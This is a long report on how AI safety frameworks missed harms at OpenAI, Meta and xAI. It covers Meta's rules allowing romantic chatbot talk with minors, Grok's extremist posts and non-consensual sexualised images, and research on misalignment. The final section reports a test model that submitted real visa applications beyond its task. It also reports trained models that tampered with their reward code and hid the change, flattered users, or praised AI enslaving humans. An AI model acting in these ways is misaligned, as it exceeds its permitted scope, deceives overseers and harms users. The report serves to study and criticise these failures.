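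The lack of a category mattered more for delusion and dependence than for suicide. Adding suicide to the safety framework would not have made short tests longer or required anyone to act on flagged messages. For delusion and dependence, OpenAI first needed definitions and a regular test. It created both outside the framework, but without the framework's published rule on when a bad result must stop a launch.

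### Are the protections working?

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

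This supports OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, and suggests that other developers' models have too. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. But simulated users can't show how a real person feels the next morning, or whether a good answer persuades them to seek help.

The protections for teenagers have had a harsher assessment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in it if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate matters because children can lie about their age. An adult whom the system misjudges can confirm their age through an outside company, but gives up some privacy by doing so.

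The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay. But testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts.

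Twelve accounts is a small sample, but the absence of alerts is hard to explain by chance. If each account independently had even a 25% chance of triggering an alert, the probability of receiving none would be about 3%. The alerts may work better on older accounts with more history, but a parent who has just linked an account would still reasonably expect to be told about an explicit conversation on suicide.

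The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer them a safe version. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that this would be like keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

OpenAI's argument is a good reason to let teenagers use a chatbot for schoolwork, but a much weaker reason to let it act as a confidant late at night. The company could restrict the second use without banning the first, and it has taken a step toward this by promising that the teen version will behave less like a friend. The institute's results suggest that OpenAI should also have tested the parental alerts more thoroughly before advertising them.

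## How did Meta approve chatbot rules that allowed romantic talk with children?

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved its written rules on how chatbots could talk to children. The rules allowed romantic conversations with minors until August 2025, when a journalist asked about them. Unlike OpenAI, which had to create a regular test for emotional dependence, Meta already had a process for this harm and people in charge of it, but the process produced a bad rule.

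### What the rules allowed

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the rules on 14 August 2025 in two articles that were later part of a Pulitzer Prize-winning entry. The rules came from an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI assistant and its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta offers these products to anyone aged 13 or over. Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved the document.

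The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document included sample dialogue for romantic roleplay with a minor, some of it physically intimate, and it allowed a chatbot to praise a child's attractiveness. In one example that the document labeled acceptable, the child was eight years old. A chatbot could not, however, describe a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable.

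This was a strange age limit because it protected children under 13, whom Meta doesn't allow on Facebook or Instagram, but gave no equivalent protection to permitted users aged 13 to 17.

Other parts of the document combined general bans with exceptions. Meta banned hate speech but allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The chatbot could not give definitive medical advice using phrases such as "I recommend", but it could tell someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It could also invent a story about a living British royal having a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the story was untrue. The image generator could show someone punching an elderly person, but not killing them.

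Meta's standards stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This is sensible, since people training a model need to know the minimum standard as well as the ideal. But it also means that by approving an example, Meta's reviewers agreed that nobody needed to correct it.

Evelyn Douek, who studies speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. Meta has spent years deciding which user posts to leave up, and some of its tolerance for troubling posts may have carried over into its chatbot rules, where it is much harder to justify because Meta's own product writes the words.

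The document also had no rule against a chatbot claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting. Horwitz's second article was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address to visit. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died on 28 March 2025. Meta declined to comment on his death.

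Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was genuine. He called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them. He said company policy already prohibited content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced it inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults, and it declined to release the revised document.

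### Was it a mistake or a decision?

Stone's explanation is possible, since reviewers can easily approve a 200-page document without reading every example, and a large company can have contradictory policies. But the standards contained a general permission, sample dialogue and a separate limit for children under 13, so someone had evidently thought about what to allow and what to prohibit.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages from early 2024, when Meta released its companion chatbots, in which employees argued about romance and minors. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the messages for a lawsuit against Meta, and they became public on 26 January 2026.

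In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have accepted this objection. According to a February message, he thought that adults should not use underage characters for romance, and that Meta should block sexually explicit conversations for at least its younger teenage users. But he also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise "choice and non-censorship", according to a summary of a meeting that month.

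In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. One said that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise, and worried that teenagers might come to use them mainly for sexual conversations.

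Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents and argued that even these showed Zuckerberg asking for protections. He has a point about the protections. The evidence about Zuckerberg is also second-hand, since the filing cites no message or memo that he wrote.

The messages don't show who wrote the passages about children or whether Zuckerberg saw them, but they are more consistent with a deliberate decision than a drafting error. If Meta was building romance chatbots for under-18s, somebody had to decide what romantic talk with minors was acceptable. An instruction to block *explicit* conversations for younger teenagers would also still allow romantic ones, which is roughly what the standards did.

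Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two people familiar with the meetings said that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded product managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

Meta also failed to enforce the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly did want. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and offered sexual roleplay to users of all ages. A stricter rule would therefore have helped only if Meta had also checked whether its chatbots followed it.

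Child safety was part of Sinha's and Davis's mandate, and they raised their concerns around the time of the launch. Their colleagues asked for parental controls but were refused, and the safety staff did not have the power to block the product.

### What would Meta's safety framework have changed?

When Horwitz asked about the chatbot rules, Meta already had a safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta acknowledged in it that the framework did not reflect "the full spectrum of risks that we assess for". The content standards dealt with some of the other risks.

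| | Content Risk Standards | *Frontier AI Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What Meta's chatbots and image generator may produce | Catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons |
| Applies to | Consumer AI products | Meta's most advanced models |
| Who approves | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the rules | A leadership team approves each release, after specialists assess the risks |
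| Public? | No | Yes |
| Main safeguard | Staff train models to avoid answers marked unacceptable | Meta holds back a high-risk model until it has reduced the risk |

If Meta had put child safety in its framework, the company would have had to set a threshold, publish it and get senior approval for each release. These requirements would probably have had very different effects.

Requiring senior approval would have changed the least. The framework's risk assessments draw on engineering, legal and policy staff, and those departments had approved the content standards. If the 2024 messages are accurate, the more senior people who would have been asked wanted looser rules. Formal approval might at least have left a clear record of who made the decision.

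A threshold would have helped only if Meta had based it on a test of behaviour, such as how often a chatbot flirts with a user who claims to be 14. The framework's thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone cause a catastrophe, but almost any chatbot can write a romantic message. A behaviour test could have exposed the inconsistent enforcement that Stone acknowledged. But testers who followed the content standards would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old, because the standards allowed it.

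The passing score would also matter. Meta's 2026 framework includes an example standard for models that pose a high biological risk. The model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions on a test of dangerous biology, and at least 40% when testers try to get around its safeguards. If teenagers tried to start a romantic roleplay one million times and Meta's chatbots deflected 80% of the attempts, 200,000 would succeed. Far more teenagers will flirt with a chatbot than will ask it for help with a biological weapon, so a child-safety test would need a much higher passing score to keep the number of failures low.

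Publishing the rules would probably have made the biggest difference. Meta removed the passages about children within weeks of Horwitz's questions, and it seems very unlikely that the company would have published them voluntarily. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Edward Markey (2025) similarly wrote that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only because of the Reuters report.

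But developers don't usually put hundreds of sample answers in a safety framework. Meta withholds some details of its threat scenarios even for the risks its framework covers. It could have published a commitment to protect children and kept the same sample answers in a private document. To expose the bad rule, Meta would have had to publish its detailed rules on chatbot behaviour, which belong in a model spec.

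### The investigations and the New Mexico ruling

The day after the Reuters articles appeared, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation through a Senate subcommittee he chaired. Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and final version of the standards, along with Meta's safety reviews and incident reports. He also wanted records showing who decided to change the rules, when and why.

Markey asked whether Meta's red team, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, used the standards. This matters because testers are unlikely to report behaviour that the standards they use permit. He also repeated his 2023 request that Meta keep minors away from its chatbots.

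Meta did so in part in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico case went to trial. It removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version. This was a much bigger change than deleting the passages, because it stopped teenagers from talking to the companions at all.

New Mexico had sued Meta in December 2023, before the company released the companions. The case mainly concerned social media, including features that led adults to children's accounts and kept teenagers on the apps. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed a $375 million penalty. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm to young people, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). These sums are for harm from Meta's platforms in general, so they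 are a poor measure of the chatbots' harm.

In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they weren't using chatbots as intended. He concluded that Meta should have expected users to misuse chatbots in harmful ways.

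He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. This forbids the romantic talk with children that the content standards had allowed. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss romantic or sexualised interactions with a minor, which is close to what Sinha had argued for in January 2024.

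The order's effectiveness will depend on how well Meta can recognise children. Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe, but decided that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect the necessary data from young children. Meta must instead improve its age estimates and treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor. The judge also exempted WhatsApp from his orders because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reasoning hardly applies to chatbots, which Meta also offers on WhatsApp.

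The order lasts five years, and Meta must file a public progress report every June and December. But it applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the measures (PBS News, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

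Later that month, Meta settled with most other states over its treatment of young people on Facebook and Instagram. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports a total of roughly $18 billion, including a separate deal with Texas. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and late-night access but admitted no wrongdoing, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

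A court order is harder to weaken than a safety framework. Biedscheid barred Meta from reducing its minimum protections against child sexual exploitation during the five years unless the state or the court agrees. Meta can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification.

### What Meta added in April 2026

Meta replaced its framework on 7 April 2026, two weeks after the jury trial ended. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk, but it did not add child safety. Meta also listed two subjects for further research: nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI that controls physical machines such as swarms of drones.

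This omission was predictable because Meta kept its four criteria and still leaves other harms to its wider safety processes. But one of those processes produced the content standards, and Meta does not explain in the new framework how it has corrected that process.

Responsibility for catastrophic risks did become clearer. The 2025 framework gave the final decision to an unspecified "leadership team". In the new version, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments and publishes the results. Either can demand more tests or safeguards before a release. A similar arrangement for chatbot behaviour would have made it easier to answer Hawley's question about who approved the rules.

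Meta now tests how its models tend to behave as well as what they can do. For example, once a model can do certain difficult tasks, Meta expects it to score at least 40% on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that xAI also uses. Flirting with a child is also a tendency, so Meta could measure it in a similar way.

The most relevant addition is Meta's promise to publish a model spec describing how each frontier model should behave. Meta also intends to test whether each model follows the spec and publish the results in a report on that model. Outsiders could then read a rule on romantic talk with minors and see how well a model follows it.

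But Meta hasn't committed to including such a rule. The topics it lists are honesty, following instructions, refusing or redirecting requests, reasonable care, and a model's values and objectives, such as accepting shutdown. A rule about romance and minors could come under refusals, but Meta could also leave it in an internal document like the content standards. The promise covers only frontier models, and a companion chatbot can run on an older model. The framework sets no date for publishing the spec. It also sets no minimum score for following the spec, so Meta could report that a model often broke the rules and release it anyway.

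## Why did testing Grok's models not prevent its extremist posts?

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. People can use Grok in an app, or they can tag the account @grok on Musk's social network, X, where it replies in public. Twice in 2025, that account posted extremist material for hours.

xAI said that someone had tampered with Grok's system prompt in May, and that a code update had brought back old instructions in July. By this account, the model itself hadn't changed, so tests that xAI ran before releasing it would probably have missed the problem. By contrast, OpenAI's flattering update was a newly trained model, and Meta's staff had approved the rules that let its chatbots flirt with children.

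### The "white genocide" posts of May 2025

Early on 14 May, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that month, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

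xAI responded the next day. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported.

Outsiders could confirm the behaviour but not its cause. CNBC asked Grok its own questions and got similar answers. But xAI didn't disclose who had made the change or its exact wording, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's output included a claim that its prompt contained an instruction to accept the genocide story as real, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often produce false statements, including about themselves.

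xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources accusing Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval and who had previously worked at OpenAI (Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025)). The explanation is plausible both times, but it doesn't reflect well on the company. If it is true, one employee could change what Grok told everyone on X, and xAI had not fixed this three months after the first incident.

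xAI promised three remedies in May, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### The antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025

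Less than eight weeks later, Grok did something worse when it published extremist posts. On Friday 4 July, Musk had announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". Over the weekend, the company had added instructions to Grok's prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game character and repeated stereotypes about Jews. In one thread, it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the source of the screenshot, and the account Grok had tagged seemed to have no connection to the woman. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into going further, but it sometimes made Nazi references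 unprompted.

xAI apologised late that Friday for "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into @grok had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to find out which ones caused the behaviour, and it blamed three:

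- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values". They had also made Grok follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, so when those posts were hateful, its replies were too.

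Some of this account fits what outsiders saw. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., and NPR noted that Grok seemed to have stopped posting text by Tuesday afternoon. Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" is also consistent with an instruction to copy people's tone.

But outsiders couldn't check how much the old instructions had mattered compared with the line xAI had deliberately added that weekend. xAI removed that line on 8 July but didn't include it among the three lines it blamed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a "flimsy excuse" and argues that the real cause was Musk's effort to build his politics into the model. It points out that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them.

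Grok's behavior under the revised prompt is also some evidence for xAI's account. When Grok returned with a similar line in its instructions, it called "MechaHitler" a bug and didn't resume the role when users asked. The old instructions therefore probably caused much of the harm, but xAI had chosen to make Grok more provocative, so a smaller mistake could lead to extremist posts.

### Did the promised remedies fail?

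Publishing the prompt was useful, but it could not have prevented the July posts. It let people read the "politically incorrect" line and argue about its effects, but only after the line was in use. The old instructions were added through other code, so someone reading the published prompt probably wouldn't have seen them.

xAI's review of changes was inadequate for this kind of error. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. Either its reviewers approved the update without noticing what it would add, or they reviewed edits to the prompt but not to the surrounding code. xAI did not explain which in its apology.

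The monitoring team has the least excuse. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Even if xAI noticed them as late as noon, Grok stayed online for another three hours. A team meant to respond quickly could have switched off the account before looking for the cause.

### Why tests before release missed the problem

A chatbot's reply depends on the model, the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the user's message. Testers who measure how a model behaves with one prompt don't know how it will behave with another. Companies can also improve a model's behaviour by changing its system prompt, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's flattery.

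Changing a prompt takes minutes, while training and testing a model can take months. Repeating every safety test for each new line of a prompt is therefore impractical, but a short test could still catch large changes in behaviour. If a new instruction made 1% of Grok's replies extremist, xAI would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply in 300 test conversations, which a computer could run and grade very quickly.

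In May, a few dozen ordinary questions might have revealed the problem, since Grok was bringing up South Africa in conversations about baseball. But someone had bypassed the review, so a test would have helped only if xAI's software blocked any prompt that hadn't passed it. In July, ordinary questions might have revealed very little because Grok was copying the tone of the posts around it. Testers would have needed to include abusive threads.

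OpenAI's framework would probably have missed these failures too, because it covers updates that give a model new capabilities, and a prompt that makes a chatbot more offensive doesn't do that.

In its June 2026 framework, xAI lists four events after which it "may" run smaller tests: the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a reason to think its earlier judgement of the risk no longer holds. Changes to the system prompt aren't on the list. The last item could cover such a change, but only if somebody at xAI already suspected the new wording was dangerous.

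### What xAI's framework covered at each stage

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. It concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, along with loss of control. It did not mention hateful or sexualised output. Most of its numerical limits were only examples, including a suggestion that a model should lie less than 50% of the time on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure.

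The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that training of Grok 3 and Grok 4 had begun around September 2024, so the draft covered neither. xAI therefore had no framework in force for the model behind Grok's extremist posts when Grok made them.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests the company had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

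Marks's criticism was fair, since nobody outside xAI could judge tests they hadn't seen. But a report on dangerous capabilities would not have predicted what went wrong next. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said on the subject. xAI corrected both problems by changing the prompt again.

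On 20 August, six weeks after the July posts, xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a framework that covered its current models. The new framework made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK a formal condition for releasing a model. That limit had almost no bearing on the July posts, because a model that expressed the same hateful opinion with and without pressure would count as honest on MASK. Evasive answers don't count as lies either, so a model could pass while rarely telling the truth.

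The MASK limit wasn't strict even for honesty, because xAI could still release a model that exceeded it. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Its framework allowed a release if the expected benefits might outweigh the risks found by a particular test.

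The August framework described system prompts as a safeguard. xAI wrote that it used them to make its models refuse criminal requests and to tell the models not to deceive users. It also counted Grok's public activity on X as a form of safety monitoring, because staff could watch the replies and respond quickly. This is partly reasonable, since public failures are easier to notice than private ones. But X users saw the July posts before xAI acted. The framework also had no procedure for testing changes to the system prompts it relied on.

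| Version | Main concern | Limit for dishonesty on MASK | Hateful or sexualised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Weapons and cyberattacks with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage; loss of control | 50%, as an example | Not named; existing models not covered |
| August 2025 | Same | 50% | Not named |
| December 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control, including California's definition of catastrophic risk | 50% | Not named |
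| June 2026 | The EU code's four risks | None | Not named, but xAI may add other risks |

The June 2026 version of xAI's framework is the most likely to cover hateful or sexualised output. In it, xAI recognises that the risks it covers may harm "fundamental rights" as well as health and safety, and promises to keep looking for other severe risks. xAI also lists employees' reports and public comments on X as ways to learn of incidents. But xAI decides whether a risk is serious enough to add, and it dropped the numerical limit on dishonesty without setting one for hate speech or sexualised images.

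### The sexualised images of winter 2025–2026

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. People used the tools to edit photographs of real women, and some children, to show them in bikinis and sexual poses without their consent, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Bloomberg counted nearly 6,700 an hour, compared with the 11,000 or so implied by the nonprofit's estimate, but it may have used a narrower definition. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire" (Computer Weekly, 2026). The totals are uncertain, but all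 three sources found a large-scale problem.

xAI could not plausibly blame a rogue employee or a forgotten piece of code this time. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. They found that xAI had loosened its restrictions on sexual material while Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. One worker estimated that from the spring of 2025, Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. That June, an X post drawing attention to the problem got more than 27 million views.

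xAI offered some of the sexual content deliberately. In the summer of 2025, it released Ani, an animated companion whose system prompt included instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. A review of prompt changes, like the one xAI promised in May, won't stop such an instruction if the company wants the chatbot to behave that way.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also knew that X's main way of finding child abuse images, matching them against a database of known ones, would miss new images made by Grok. But they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

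xAI's own safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December, around the time the editing tools reached X.

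A category for sexualised images in xAI's framework might have helped in part, because xAI's frameworks call for a "risk owner" for the risks they cover. The February draft proposed one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. With an owner for sexualised images, X's staff would have known whom to contact. A category is much less likely to have changed the decision to launch, since managers at X had already heard the warnings and Musk was pushing for a less restricted product. The framework that xAI published on 30 December, when the images were already spreading, didn't mention them.

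Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He blamed any unexpected results on "adversarial hacking" of its prompts and said xAI would fix such bugs immediately. His statement about nudity is compatible with the nonprofit's estimate, which counted sexualised images, including those of people in revealing clothes. The hacking explanation is less convincing, because many users had simply asked Grok to put someone in a bikini.

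xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, then restricted edits of real people about a week later. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that it was still relatively easy to make revealing deepfakes, even with a free account. Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. The publicity had brought in new users, which gave the company little commercial reason to be stricter.

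After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building systems to detect abuse and protect children. But Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led its research and safety work, left in February (Fortune, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026). A former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to help xAI work faster.

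Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, made a more specific allegation in a June 2026 lawsuit. He says he was fired in September 2025, after complaining repeatedly to supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety and shortly before he was due to present on the subject to the company's leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). If a court accepts his account, it would mean that an employee risked dismissal for raising safety concerns at xAI three months before the image tools reached X.

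### How regulators responded

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). British law thus requires companies to update risk assessments before such changes, a check that xAI's framework left out. Adding an image editor to a social network is a significant change even if the model behind it stays the same. It is less clear whether adding a few lines to a system prompt would qualify.

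The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month, which was still undecided in early December. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must identify and reduce the risks its service creates. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because Grok is either part of X or a related system. In practice, X had much the same freedom as a developer writing a safety framework, because it chose what to assess and nobody corrected that choice until the harm was public.

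The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, effective early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the existing one. A company can't avoid a specific ban by omitting a product from a risk report, but someone still has to enforce the ban.

Ofcom has made some progress without a final ruling. In October 2026, it announced that X had met its targets for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly, and had changed its systems to block pornography consistently for under-18s and users who hadn't verified their age. But Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled the hateful and terrorist material itself. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects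 had not consented.

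## Who is responsible for small signs of misalignment in released models?

In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. It was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that none of the applications went through and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

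Unlike Grok's extremist posts, this did almost no damage. It is still a sign of misalignment, because the model did something nobody had asked for. A model with access to a company's bank account could do much more damage by acting the same way. Released models also show small signs, such as exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score or agreeing with whatever the user believes.

Several teams could take charge of a small sign of misalignment in a released model. Product staff might treat it as a bug, and alignment researchers might want to know how training produced it. The people who run the safety framework might worry that a more capable model with the same habit would be hard to control. But each team has a reason to leave it to the others, since the product mostly works, the researchers don't decide on launches, and the harm is far below the framework's threshold.

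### Do small signs predict large ones?

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to flatter users could progress to serious misconduct. They trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad behaviour, from agreeing with a user's politics to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model without this training never changed the code in 100,000 trials.

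Training the model not to flatter people made the later tampering less common but didn't eliminate it. This is fairly direct evidence that sycophancy can lead to worse behavior. However, the tampering rate was about 0.1%, in a model that researchers had deliberately rewarded for misbehaving at every step.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger effect the next year. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them, then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in general.

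In a control experiment, the user in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The effect disappeared, though the code was the same. The original model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, as well as how to write bad code.

Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a very small model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona" largely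 controlled the behaviour. They could also reverse the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

These experiments used data that no developer would knowingly choose. Reward gaming, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developer wanted, is closer to ordinary practice because it happens by accident in real training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied it at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew could be gamed.

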